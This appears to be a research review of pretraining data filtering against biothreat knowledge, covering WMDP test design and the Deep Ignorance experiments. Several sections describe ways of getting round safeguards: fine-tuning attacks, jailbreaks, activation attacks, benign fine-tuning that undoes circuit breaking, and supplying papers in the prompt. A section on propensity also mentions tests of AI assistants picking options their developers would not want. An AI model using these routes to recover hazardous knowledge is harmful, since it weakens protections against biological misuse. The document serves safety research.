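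| Prompted classifier | Instructions to flag text that violates the constitution | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Second prompted classifier | The same, with a constitution about a different aspect of the subject | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Loss comparison | How much better the canary predicts the document than the base model does | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| FastText | Single words and pairs of neighbouring words | A classifier orders of magnitude cheaper than the small model |
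| Named-entity list | How densely the document mentions listed names | String matching, the cheapest method |

They made the canary in two ways, by fine-tuning a base model on harmful documents and by putting such documents in a model's prompt.

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for testing these methods, so they generated them. For the harmless documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering school and university subjects. For the harmful ones, a version of the same model without refusal training answered WMDP questions. The first prompted classifier scored highest on these documents, with an F1 of 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned classifier with 0.94. They left the named-entity list out of this test because it covers only some kinds of harm.

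Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run over the whole corpus, so the researchers used the fine-tuned classifier instead. They also built two variants of this filter, one that added the named-entity list in parallel and one that added the prompted classifier as a second step. They read samples of the flagged documents and found the kind of content they wanted to remove. This is useful evidence about precision, but it cannot show what the filter missed.

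They then pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of examples in each. To make up the numbers they drew the filtered set from a larger pool. They measured harmful knowledge with WMDP, and looked for damage in natural science, the rest of MMLU, maths, prose and code. All results are relative to the unfiltered model. For multiple-choice tests the formula is:

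score = (filtered accuracy − chance accuracy) / (unfiltered accuracy − chance accuracy)

For prose and code they used perplexity, a measure of prediction error:

score = 2 − (filtered perplexity / unfiltered perplexity)

A score of 1 means no change on either scale, but a drop of the same size can reflect different amounts of damage. A model scores 0 on a multiple-choice subject if it loses all its knowledge of that subject, but it scores 0 on prose only if its perplexity doubles. Moderate damage could therefore leave the prose score very close to 1.

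Chen and colleagues varied each filter's threshold and plotted harmful knowledge against a useful ability. Aggressive filtering hurt performance in natural science most, so they used that subject to choose between filters. Adding the named-entity list did not consistently help, perhaps because the fine-tuned classifier already caught most of the documents that mention those names. The two-step filter failed, since models trained on its output scored slightly higher on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, than models trained on unfiltered text.

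They therefore chose the fine-tuned classifier alone. Filtering with it appeared to do little or no damage to four of the five useful abilities. The maths results were noisier, and filtering appeared to help at some thresholds and hurt at others. At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, with no significant drop on any of the other tests.

### Why the best detector on the test made a worse filter

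Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for why the two-step filter failed. The first is that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones on which the prompted classifier did well. The second is that harm may be too subtle to specify in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can learn it from examples.

The first explanation is very plausible. The test documents were answers to exam questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both wrote and judged them, so its own style may have made them easy to sort. Web forums and scanned patents look quite different. O'Brien and colleagues saw something similar when ordinary web documents lowered the precision of their keyword list. But the fine-tuned classifier was applied to the same new kinds of documents and still produced a working filter. The change of documents can therefore explain the result only if it hurt the prompted classifier much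 more. The second explanation could account for that difference, and the difficulties that Mendu and colleagues had with prompts are consistent with it.

The way the two classifiers were combined may also have contributed. The second step presumably rechecked only documents that the first had flagged, since running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on everything was too expensive. If so, it could only return documents to the corpus. If it returned many harmful ones, the filtered corpus would have been close to the unfiltered one, and random variation between training runs could have raised the WMDP score slightly as easily as lowered it. The rise is therefore weak evidence that the filter made anything worse.

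Experts could test these explanations by labelling a few thousand real pretraining documents, including some that neither classifier flagged. Running both classifiers on them would show which harmful documents the second step put back. In any case, a lead of 0.02 in F1 on synthetic documents is little reason to prefer the prompted classifier.

### How large the reduction was

WMDP questions have four options, so random guessing scores 25 per cent. The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above that and the filtered model 5.8 points above it. The ratio of 5.8 to 8.7 is 0.667, which gives the 33 per cent reduction that Chen and colleagues report. Accuracy itself fell by 2.9 points. If every answer was either reliably correct or a random guess, the unfiltered model answered only 11.6 per cent of the questions reliably and the filtered model only 7.7 per cent.

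Chen and colleagues give both accuracies as ±0.4 but do not define the figure. Suppose that it is a standard error and that the errors of the two models are independent. The gap of 2.9 points then has a standard error of 0.4 × √2, or 0.57, and is clearly greater than zero. The error on the relative reduction is larger, because both the top and the bottom of the fraction are uncertain:

standard error ≈ (5.8 / 8.7) × √((0.4 / 5.8)² + (0.4 / 8.7)²) ≈ 0.055

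This gives a 95 per cent range of about 22 to 44 per cent for the reduction. If the ±0.4 is already a 95 per cent interval, the range narrows to about 28 to 39 per cent.

The ±0.4 is too small to include the luck of which questions are on the test. A model with 33.7 per cent accuracy on 4,157 questions has a standard error of 0.73 points from that source alone, and more if the team used only the biology and chemistry questions. An error of 0.4 would take about 14,000 questions. Some of this luck cancels out because both models answered the same questions, so *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating the error from the difference between the two models' scores on each question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60 per cent below their true size.

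Variation between training runs may matter more. If WMDP scores varied between seeds as much as test scores did for some of the *DataDecide* corpora, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 2.8 points, almost as large as the reported gap. WMDP scores may well vary less, and a consistent drop at neighbouring thresholds would make chance a less likely explanation. But the noisy maths results suggest that differences between runs were not negligible.

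Chen and colleagues also picked the threshold of 0.939 after seeing the curves. The best-looking point on a noisy curve usually looks good partly by luck, so the true reduction at that threshold is probably somewhat smaller than 33 per cent. Training new pairs of models at 0.939 with different seeds would give an estimate without this selection bias and directly measure the variation between runs.

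## Testing what the filtered model knows

Chen and colleagues' filtered model scored 2.9 points lower on WMDP than their unfiltered one. A drop like that can mean the model knows less about weapons-related science, or only that it is worse at multiple-choice tests. Researchers use several kinds of test to distinguish between these explanations.

### Loss on unseen text

Held-out loss on target text is the most direct measure, because pretraining works by lowering the same quantity. Rathi and Radford computed it on medical papers from PubMed, biology papers from bioRxiv, and papers on other subjects from arXiv and PhilPapers. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to remove misfiled papers and then dropped off-topic tokens, so that the medical loss would depend more on medical content and less on the surrounding prose.

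A low loss shows that the model predicts the text well, which is not quite the same as knowing the subject. A model can pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers without learning which drug treats which disease. Facts also make up little of the text. If one token in fifty states a fact, and the loss on those tokens rises by 1, the average loss rises by only 0.02.

A high loss also does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge. Rathi and Radford applied RMU, an unlearning method, to models trained on unfiltered text. Their largest unlearned model started with about three times the medical loss of the token-filtered one, but its loss fell steeply after a couple of steps of fine-tuning, so the weights probably still held much of the knowledge. They also point out that loss masking acts directly on the loss for medical words, which gives it an advantage on this measure. They therefore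 tested their largest models on exam questions as well.

### Multiple choice and its clues

WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP, is the usual test for biothreat filtering. It has 1,273 of the 3,668 questions in the current WMDP (the first release had 4,157). They cover subjects such as viral vectors, the history of biological weapons, and reverse genetics (reconstructing viruses from their genetic sequence). Li and colleagues had experts write the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

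The prompt contains a question and four options, and the model's answer is the letter, A, B, C or D, to which it gives the highest probability. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. The inference from a low score holds only if the model can answer questions in this format.

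High scores are also doubtful because the options often give the answer away. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46 per cent, not far below the 52.8 per cent their unfiltered model scored. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) puts the longest-answer score at 42 per cent and reports that options like "All of the above" are usually correct. In that study, a small Google model answered 172 questions correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options. For 39 of them, it still chose the correct option in every order after the researchers deleted the question.

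Guessing from the options sometimes takes real knowledge, though. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a list containing a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink, or it might use its knowledge to work out that the missing question was about recycling.

Adding options to a multiple-choice question makes guessing harder. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) finds that models with near-perfect accuracy on questions with a few options often do worse with a hundred, mainly because they struggle to tell similar answers apart.

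### The two subsets of WMDP-Bio

To build a subset that resists guessing, O'Brien and colleagues gave three larger models the options without the questions and removed the 405 questions that all three answered correctly, which left the 868 questions of WMDP-Bio Robust. The models scored between 50 and 55 per cent. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain these scores, since the training data of one of the three, Llama 3.3, ends in December 2023 and WMDP came out in March 2024. Luck explains few of the removals, because three models guessing at random would all be right on only one question in 64, or about 20 in total.

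On the 868 remaining questions, the three models' accuracy when not shown the question works out at 27 to 34 per cent. This is close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, but removing the questions they got right was bound to lower their accuracy.

Many of the removed questions probably did test biology. The strongly filtered model's lead over chance was about half the unfiltered model's, both on the removed questions and on the ones that were kept. If exam tricks alone were enough to answer the removed questions, filtering out biology text should have made little difference to scores on them.

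The other subset, WMDP-Bio Verified Cloze, hides the options from the model. The prompt has only the question, and the researchers calculate how probable the model finds each of the four answers as a continuation:

score = (1/n) × Σ log p(answer token | question and earlier answer tokens)

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer. Without the division, long answers would be at a disadvantage, since every extra token lowers the total. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Some questions make no sense in this form, such as those with "All of the above" among the answers or those that ask which of the following is the most dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to find 197 such questions and removed them, leaving 1,076. They did not remove questions for being guessable, so at least 208 of the 405 guessable ones are also in the cloze subset. The cloze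 format guards against this guessing because the model cannot compare the options.

Scores fall on both subsets, by amounts that vary between models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five models, none of which were trained with the biothreat filter.

| Model | All of WMDP-Bio | Robust subset | Cloze subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered 6.9B baseline | 52.8 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
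| OLMo-2 7B | 67.3 | 58.3 | 42.9 |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.6 | 61.4 | 49.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 64.6 | 46.3 |

Gemma scores about nine points above the baseline on the Robust subset and level with it on the cloze subset. Llama scores higher than Tulu on multiple choice but lower on cloze, even though both started from the same pretrained model. Post-training alone can evidently change which of two models appears to have more biology knowledge.

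In multiple choice, a model can identify the right answer or rule out the wrong ones. In cloze, it has to assign one particular wording a higher probability than three others, and a common phrase may score higher than a rare technical term even when the model would have chosen the term from a list. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) finds that some tasks suit letter scoring and others suit cloze, so neither can serve as the true measure. The choice of format can also change a conclusion. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), fine-tuning appeared to restore an unlearned model's lost knowledge when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer letters, but much less so when they compared the probabilities of the answer texts.

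How models store facts may be part of the explanation. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tracked 230 simple facts, such as the capitals of countries, across 105 saved versions of a seven-billion-parameter model. They tested each fact in six formats. If the model kept a single store of facts, a fact it could recall in one format should also be available in any other format it had mastered. In 47.9 per cent of the 1,031 testable cases, the fact was not available. Facts the model could produce usually carried over to formats in which it only had to recognise them, but facts it could recognise carried over less reliably to formats in which it had to produce them. A filtered model that does badly in one format may therefore still know the fact in another.

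### Free response and open-book questions

Asking a model to answer in its own words is the test closest to how people use it. Rathi and Radford gave their largest models chat training, then asked them common health questions from HealthSearchQA. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer was relevant, coherent and correct. The researchers also gave the models general instructions as a control, because a model that is bad at conversation would also do badly on the health questions.

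Correctness needs to be judged separately because wrong answers can be fluent. Asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with document filtering listed *Salmonella* and some fungal poisons, while the unfiltered model named the right bacterium, *Clostridium botulinum*. The judge has to know the subject well enough to notice such errors, which is harder to guarantee for obscure virology than for botulism. Free-response questions can also miss knowledge, since a model that explains something badly may still recognise the right explanation.

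Open-book questions supply the answer in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. They asked for questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it, and told Claude to avoid making the correct answer the longest. They then tested each model with and without the abstracts.

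The filtered models did well when given the abstracts. They could evidently read the questions and use the format, so missing knowledge is the best explanation for their weaker results without the abstracts. Models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, did badly even when the text they were given contained the answer. However, an open-book score doesn't measure what the weights contain, and finding a fact in one abstract is far easier than drawing up a plan from many papers.

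### When the unfiltered model barely beats chance

A comparison can only show the loss of knowledge that the unfiltered model displays in the first place:

largest visible loss = unfiltered accuracy − chance accuracy

Guessing scores 25 per cent on average on a four-option test, so if the unfiltered model scores 27 per cent, even a perfect filter can lower the score by only 2 points (the floor problem). O'Brien and colleagues trained their models until the unfiltered one reached about 50 per cent on WMDP-Bio, which left room for a drop of 28 points on the full test, 18 on the Robust subset and 11 on the cloze subset.

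The cloze subset has 1,076 questions, so the difference in score between two such models has a standard error of about 2 points from question sampling alone, if their errors are independent. The subset can therefore show that a filter removed all of the tested knowledge, but removing a quarter of it would lower the score by about 3 points, which would be hard to detect. Variation between training runs makes this even harder.

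The floor also hides differences between filtered models. Two models may both score 25 per cent even though one filter left more target text in the corpus. Held-out loss can still distinguish the two models.

Some models score at chance because they cannot use the multiple-choice format. Rathi and Radford's models got 23 per cent right before training on 122,000 multiple-choice questions and 66 per cent on similar questions afterwards. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) found the same effect with MMLU. Without practice, models began to beat chance at about the training compute of the open model Pythia with 6.9 billion weights. After 64,000 practice examples, they did so at about the compute of the 410-million-weight version. Practice can therefore raise a small unfiltered model's score above chance, so that it can be compared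 with a filtered model's.

### When practice looks like knowledge

Practice with a test's format can also raise a model's score without adding knowledge. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models and found that those trained after November 2023 beat older ones by an average of 7 points on MMLU for the same training compute. The advantage disappeared when they either fine-tuned every model on the same set of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions or switched to cloze scoring. On two tests that normally use cloze scoring, newer models had no clear advantage until the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice. The newer models were mostly better at the multiple-choice format and did not necessarily know more.

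A biology filter deletes quizzes and exam papers along with other biology text, so the filtered model trains on fewer test questions. If it scores lower for that reason, the result can be mistaken for a lack of biology knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues checked for this by fine-tuning the unfiltered model and one filtered model on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that their keyword list flagged. Both models gained about 2 points on the Robust subset, so the gap hardly changed. This is good evidence that the filtered model had less biology knowledge. Both models had already trained on many questions, since 17 per cent of their midtraining text came from Flan, a collection of instructions and questions. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, recommend giving all models the same training before any benchmark.

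Training a filtered model on false text can raise its test scores. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on biology papers that Claude had rewritten to be wrong, and the models often did better on the biothreat tests. The researchers suspect that biology-like text helped the models exploit clues in the questions.

### Knowledge and propensity

All these tests measure knowledge, meaning whether the model can give the right answer to a question. A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when it could do several things, such as help with a harmful request or refuse it. Researchers can coax a model as hard as they like in a knowledge test, because coaxing it into reliably correct answers shows that it had the knowledge, but in a propensity test the coaxing changes the behaviour they are trying to measure.

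O'Brien and colleagues tested both propensity and knowledge with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. GPT-4o graded each response on whether the model refused and how correct and specific its answer was. A model can comply with a request for bomb-making instructions but lack the knowledge to give useful ones, and a model that refuses may still have that knowledge. To check whether their unlearned models still had knowledge that didn't show in their answers, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the right answers from the models' internal activity. It did only slightly better than chance.

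A low score on WMDP-Bio therefore does not show that a model would refuse to help an attacker. Success in filtering out one kind of text also does not predict success with another. O'Brien and colleagues tested another team's model, trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that it was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests than its unfiltered counterpart, and easier to sway with examples in the prompt.

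Propensity tests still depend on knowledge. Tice and colleagues measured how often a model playing an AI assistant picks the option its developers would not want. A model that doesn't understand the options may pick almost at random, which with two options would give a misalignment rate near 50 per cent. If filtering changes the misalignment rate, researchers need to check that the filtered model still understands the scenarios.

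## Removing biothreat text: the Deep Ignorance experiments

*Deep Ignorance* is one of the most detailed public tests of whether filtering can keep dangerous knowledge out of a language model. O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford released it in August 2025 and published the final version at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. They removed text about the science behind biological weapons from a training corpus, trained several models from scratch on the rest, and compared them with a model trained on the full corpus. They also tested whether fine-tuning the filtered models on the missing subject would give them that knowledge.

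### What the filters removed

Every model trained on 500 billion tokens from the web corpus DCLM, then 50 billion from a midtraining mix. Half of that mix was more web text, and most of the rest was scientific papers, Wikipedia and the Flan instruction collection. O'Brien and colleagues included more science than is usual in midtraining because they wanted the unfiltered model to do well on WMDP-Bio, so that there would be more knowledge for filtering to remove.

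O'Brien and colleagues based their definition of the target domain on a collection of papers from Li and colleagues, who made that test. The collection had 24,453 papers on the subjects the test covers, including the papers behind its questions, and 66,360 on general biology. O'Brien and colleagues used the language model Llama 3.3 to pick out technical terms from 15,231 of the target papers and to classify whether each term by itself pointed to biological risk. To produce the final keyword list, they dropped any term that appeared too often in general biology.

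The second stage was a classifier built on ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that can process 8,192 tokens at once. O'Brien and colleagues trained it on 198,184 labelled documents. Almost all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but the same knowledge could appear on the web in lectures or exam questions. The researchers therefore added web pages labelled by Llama 3.3 and papers that a smaller Llama model had rewritten in those forms.

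The researchers combined the two stages into a strong filter and a weak one. The strong filter deleted every document the keyword list flagged, which was 8.42 per cent of pretraining documents and 9.36 per cent of midtraining documents. The weak filter did the same in pretraining, but in midtraining it deleted a flagged document only if the classifier's score was also above a threshold, which removed 4.96 per cent of documents. The names are a little misleading, because both filtered models were trained without the same 34.5 million web documents and differed only in the last eleventh of their training.

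Both filtered models repeated a small part of the remaining text to reach 550 billion tokens. In the weakly filtered midtraining data, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed text with documents that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, to keep the amount of science about the same. The weakly filtered model therefore lost less text than the strongly filtered one and also saw more science, so either could explain a difference between their scores.

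O'Brien and colleagues preferred deleting too much to deleting too little. The excess can be estimated from another model they released, whose filter deleted a flagged document only if the classifier gave it at least an even chance of belonging to the target domain. That filter removed just 0.94 per cent of pretraining documents and 2.02 per cent of midtraining documents. If the classifier was right, only about one in nine of the documents that the keyword list removed from pretraining belonged to the target domain, and about one in five in midtraining.

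Even the weak filter made some odd deletions, because it removed any document with a single passage above a probability threshold of about 1 per cent. A random sample of the deleted documents includes an encyclopaedia entry on a 2020 college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, a news story about oil prices, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure either filter's recall on the real corpus, because labelling enough documents would have taken a lot of work. They infer from the low test scores that recall was high enough.

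The full two-stage pipeline, used in both pretraining and midtraining, took 0.83 per cent as much computing as training a model. About half of that went to generating examples for the classifier. Running the classifier over the flagged documents took about 0.25 per cent as much computing as training.

### What the filtered models lost

The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
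|---|---|---|---|
| All of WMDP-Bio | 52.8 | 41.2 | 39.9 |
| WMDP-Bio, Robust subset | 43.2 | 33.9 | 34.7 |
| WMDP-Bio, cloze subset | 36.3 | 26.8 | 24.4 |
| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 44.9 | 44.8 | 43.2 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4 | 76.9 | 75.7 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1 | 54.1 | 47.3 |
| HellaSwag (plausible next events) | 55.8 | 55.8 | 55.9 |

On the cloze subset, where the prompt omits the answer options, filtering removed nearly all the knowledge the test could detect. The strongly filtered model scored slightly below the 25 per cent expected from guessing and the weakly filtered model slightly above it, but a lead of 1.8 points could easily be due to chance.

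Filtering had less effect on multiple-choice scores. Both filtered models kept about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, on the full test and on the Robust subset. The best filters brought scores down to nearly random chance only on the cloze subset, though O'Brien and colleagues give this as the result for WMDP-Bio in their summary for general readers. The remaining lead on the Robust subset may come partly from clues in the options, which the researchers reduced but probably did not eliminate. It may also reflect real knowledge, because recognising a right answer takes less knowledge than producing it. Chen and colleagues' filter at Anthropic removed a third of the lead on WMDP, but they used a different model and probably different questions.

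The loss is unlikely to be an accident of the random seed. O'Brien and colleagues also trained models with the two-stage filter in pretraining, which gave them four filtered models. These scored between 34 and 37 per cent on the Robust subset and between 24 and 27 per cent on the cloze subset, well below the unfiltered model on both. The four probably came from only two pretraining runs, so they are not all independent, but their scores agree closely. The scores are also too close to rank the filters by. The weak filter did better on the Robust subset and the strong filter on the cloze subset, both by small margins.

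Filtering barely changed general abilities. The weakly filtered model had the highest average across the four general tests, 57.9 per cent against 56.1 for the unfiltered model, but nearly all of that lead comes from LAMBADA. Without LAMBADA, the averages are 59.0 per cent for the unfiltered model, 59.2 for the weakly filtered one and 58.3 for the strongly filtered one.

The strong filter's main drawback was a 1.7-point drop on MMLU. This may be a real effect of careless deletion in midtraining, where 30 per cent of the text was academic. The two models whose midtraining data went through the keyword list alone both scored 43.2, while the two whose data also went through the classifier scored 43.9 and 44.8. With so few runs, a difference of about a point is only weak evidence.

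O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that deleting nearly a tenth of the documents did so little harm, and they concluded that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. That is a fair conclusion from these four tests, but the tests cover little of the knowledge that an expert in a neighbouring field would miss if it were removed. The researchers also put together a separate set of harmless biology questions from MMLU, but left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap so much with WMDP-Bio.

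### Filtering against safeguards added later

O'Brien and colleagues also compared filtering with two safeguards they added to the unfiltered model after pretraining. One was circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful text. The other combined circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, in which researchers disturb the model's internal activity to bring back the unwanted behaviour and train the model to resist.

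Neither filtering nor circuit breaking was clearly better as long as nobody changed the weights. Circuit breaking produced lower scores on multiple choice and held up better when the prompt contained 16 solved examples. Filtering produced lower scores on cloze and, on average, held up better against a computer-optimised prefix designed to draw out correct answers. Attacks on the filtered models' internal activity raised their multiple-choice scores by a surprising amount but did not work on cloze. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that these attacks improved the models' test-taking rather than uncovering hidden biology knowledge.

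Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking, even though the articles taught the model nothing about biothreats. The same training did not change the filtered models' scores. A company that fine-tunes a circuit-broken open-weight model on its own documents could therefore remove the safeguard without noticing. The result also suggests that circuit breaking only hides the knowledge.

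Developers can combine filtering with circuit breaking. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them more resistant to attacks that put solved examples in the prompt and to attacks that alter their internal activations. Results on the other tests were similar.

### Teaching the subject back

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the target papers for up to 10,000 updates and about 300 million tokens. Ten earlier studies of fine-tuning attacks had stopped after between 8 and 3,000 updates. The test was also demanding because the exam questions came from the same collection of papers. The circuit-broken models soon returned to the unfiltered model's level. The filtered models also improved, but were still noticeably worse than the unfiltered model at the end.

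Deep Ignorance defines tamper resistance only as the filtered model's score staying below the unfiltered model's. A gap at the end of fine-tuning meets this definition, but an attacker who recovers most of a skill may not care about the rest. The attack also took only about 34 chip-hours, compared with more than 15,000 for pretraining.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 updates is not very many, and that anyone able to run a hundred can probably run thousands. They hope attackers will lack good text, partly because WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make. But that sum also paid for thousands of expert-written questions, so it is a poor guide to the cost of the text alone. Dangerous material might be harder to collect than these fairly harmless papers, but they note that nobody has a good account of how the effort of collecting it relates to the damage it could do.

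Later work has made the resistance look less certain. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) reports fine-tuning the released unfiltered and strongly filtered models. It disputes that the filtered model recovered more slowly because of the missing information. If Rosati, Carbo and colleagues are right, the filtered model still knew less when O'Brien and colleagues released it, but its slow recovery would no longer be good evidence of how deep its ignorance was.

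Other studies suggest that models can regain abilities that filtering removed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studies models that learn from protein sequences instead of words. Further training largely restored their lost abilities, though larger models needed more compute. Filtering may not be the most durable option, since *DETER* (2026) reports that actively suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining resisted fine-tuning better than filtering alone. Experiments that measure recovery by held-out loss instead of exam scores find that it takes much less text.

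### Supplying the missing text in the prompt

Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. On the open-book questions, the filtered models came close to the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the small remaining gap came from background knowledge, which helps a reader understand an abstract.

Circuit breaking prevented this use of the abstracts, but fine-tuning the models undid that protection. None of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with a helpful prompt. Anyone with the weights can do both, which limits how well any of these safeguards can protect an open-weight model.

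A company that keeps its weights private could make use of the same weakness. It could train a model without the sensitive material, store that material in a separate library, and connect the library only when a vetted scientist is using the model.

O'Brien and colleagues played down the danger from search tools because a person who can search for a document could also read it without the model's help. This argument is reasonable for a chatbot that answers one question at a time, but less convincing for an agent that can search for hundreds of papers, compare them and carry out long tasks. Such an agent saves skilled work even for someone who could have found every paper alone.

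### Training on false biology

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model that has learned false information about a subject is even more resistant than one that has learned nothing about it. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the target papers in two ways. One version contained errors meant to fool a non-expert, with names and numbers swapped for plausible substitutes. In the other, Claude replaced the science so thoroughly with school-level cell biology that the papers became partly nonsense. The researchers mixed each version into the midtraining data of a strongly filtered model.

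The false papers seemed to slow relearning slightly on multiple choice, but on the other tests they backfired more often than they helped. This was unexpected because Anthropic researchers had earlier changed a model's beliefs with synthetic documents. O'Brien and colleagues think part of the problem was that Claude rewrote each paper separately. False accounts of the same virus could therefore differ between papers, so the model never saw a consistent set of errors to believe.

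The failure does not rule out the idea. A more careful set of documents, all telling the same false story, might work better.

### How far the results reach

All of these models have 6.9 billion weights, handle only text and had no assistant training. Without that training, O'Brien and colleagues could measure only whether a model picks the right answer, not whether it could guide someone through a piece of work. Post-training might also make a model better at using what little it has learned.

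The models are also weak for their size, because the researchers stopped training at a score of about 50 per cent on WMDP-Bio and spent the rest of their budget on filters. A stronger model might learn facts from passing mentions that these models could not use, and so retain more knowledge after the same filtering. But it would also learn more from unfiltered text, so filtering could remove more. The experiments do not show whether the overall effect would be larger or smaller.

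WMDP-Bio measures only proxy knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues do not claim to have measured the risk of a biological attack, which would also depend on laboratory skill, planning and materials. They used the test's boundary between safe and unsafe knowledge and did not draw one for a real product, where many questions would be hard to classify. They also warn that their attacks on the models show only the minimum that a determined person could extract.

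### Would filtering work for a more capable model?

Much of the disagreement about filtering concerns models far more capable than these. A model that is good at chemistry, biology and reasoning might work out what the filter removed, since people once made the same discoveries without a text to learn them from. However, filtering targets facts that are hard to deduce, such as which mutations someone observed in a particular experiment. *Deep Ignorance* offers little evidence on whether a more capable model could work out the missing science, because a model that scores 45 per cent on MMLU was never likely to do so.

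Another objection is that no filter can be both safe and useful. A narrow filter could leave too much ability in place, and a broad one could remove biology that medical researchers need, so a developer may reasonably prefer to keep the knowledge and monitor how people use it. The small change in MMLU scores is some evidence against this objection, although MMLU questions are well below research level. A developer could also make two versions, one for the public and one for registered scientists that is trained further on the deleted text. This would be practical because a filtered model can learn the subject later, which is also why fine-tuning attacks are a worry.

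A company that hosts its own model might not need filtering. It has to monitor for misuse of the model's search tools anyway, and the same monitoring would catch requests for dangerous knowledge stored in the weights. Filtering still gives the company some protection if the monitoring fails or someone steals the weights. It could also help the company argue that its model is safe. Several researchers cited by O'Brien and colleagues hold that a model that resists many kinds of tampering probably lacks the dangerous ability rather than concealing it.

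Developers cannot monitor how an open-weight model is used, so filtering has more to contribute. But an attacker can also fine-tune such a model and supply documents in the prompt, a combination that defeated every model in the study. The experiments support filtering as a way to make misuse harder, particularly for people with little data or skill, but they do not support releasing a highly capable model on the basis of filtering alone.

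### What others have done with the models

O'Brien and colleagues released 18 models, including saved versions from before midtraining. In its model card, *deep ignorance unfiltered*, EleutherAI recommends them for research on pretraining, interpretability, training data and unlearning. The release spares other researchers much of the cost of a controlled comparison, as it did for Tice and colleagues.

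*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) tests whether ignorance can pass from one model to another. It uses a Deep Ignorance model as a teacher for Zephyr-7B-beta, an existing model of similar size trained without this filter. The experiment compares the resulting model with a version of Zephyr that underwent unlearning, and checks whether the effect lasts after fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. If the method works well, developers could gain some of the benefit of filtering without pretraining a new model.

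EleutherAI researchers have used the strongly filtered model to find out which tokens help it learn the subject that was filtered out. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained the model on mostly biology text and estimated how much each token improved its answers on the Robust subset. Repeating the training without the most influential tenth of the tokens raised the model's loss on that subset by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they left out a random tenth.

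That is about a twentyfold difference, so the model evidently learned much of what it knew from a small part of the text. This suggests that a filter could delete far less than the 34.5 million documents in *Deep Ignorance* and still remove much of the knowledge, provided that it finds the right passages. It also makes missed passages more harmful, because a model could learn a good deal from a few influential ones.

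## How much filtered text can leak through

Every filter misses some of its target. Comparing one filtered model with one unfiltered model cannot show how much the missed text matters, because it tests only one filter strength. In a dose-response study, researchers train several models that differ only in how much target text remains. The name comes from medicine, where researchers compare the effects of different doses of a drug on groups of patients. In a filtering study, the dose is the residual share, the fraction of target text that remains after filtering, which runs from zero for a perfect filter to one for no filter.

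Chen and colleagues moved a filter's threshold for weapons text, and Rathi and Radford did the same for medical text. This is a rough way to vary how much text on a subject leaks through, but a stricter threshold also changes which documents remain, and those may not be typical of the subject.

### Varying the dose directly

Marosi and Antal controlled how much filtered text leaked through, in most runs by masking the loss on a fixed fraction of a skill's tokens. They trained models on chess games, Othello games, molecules written as strings of characters, nested brackets and web text. The largest chess model had 3 billion weights, and the largest web-text models had 7 billion. In chess, the skill is getting out of check. A model's score is the probability it gives to legal escapes, divided by the total probability it gives to legal escapes and moves that leave the king under attack.

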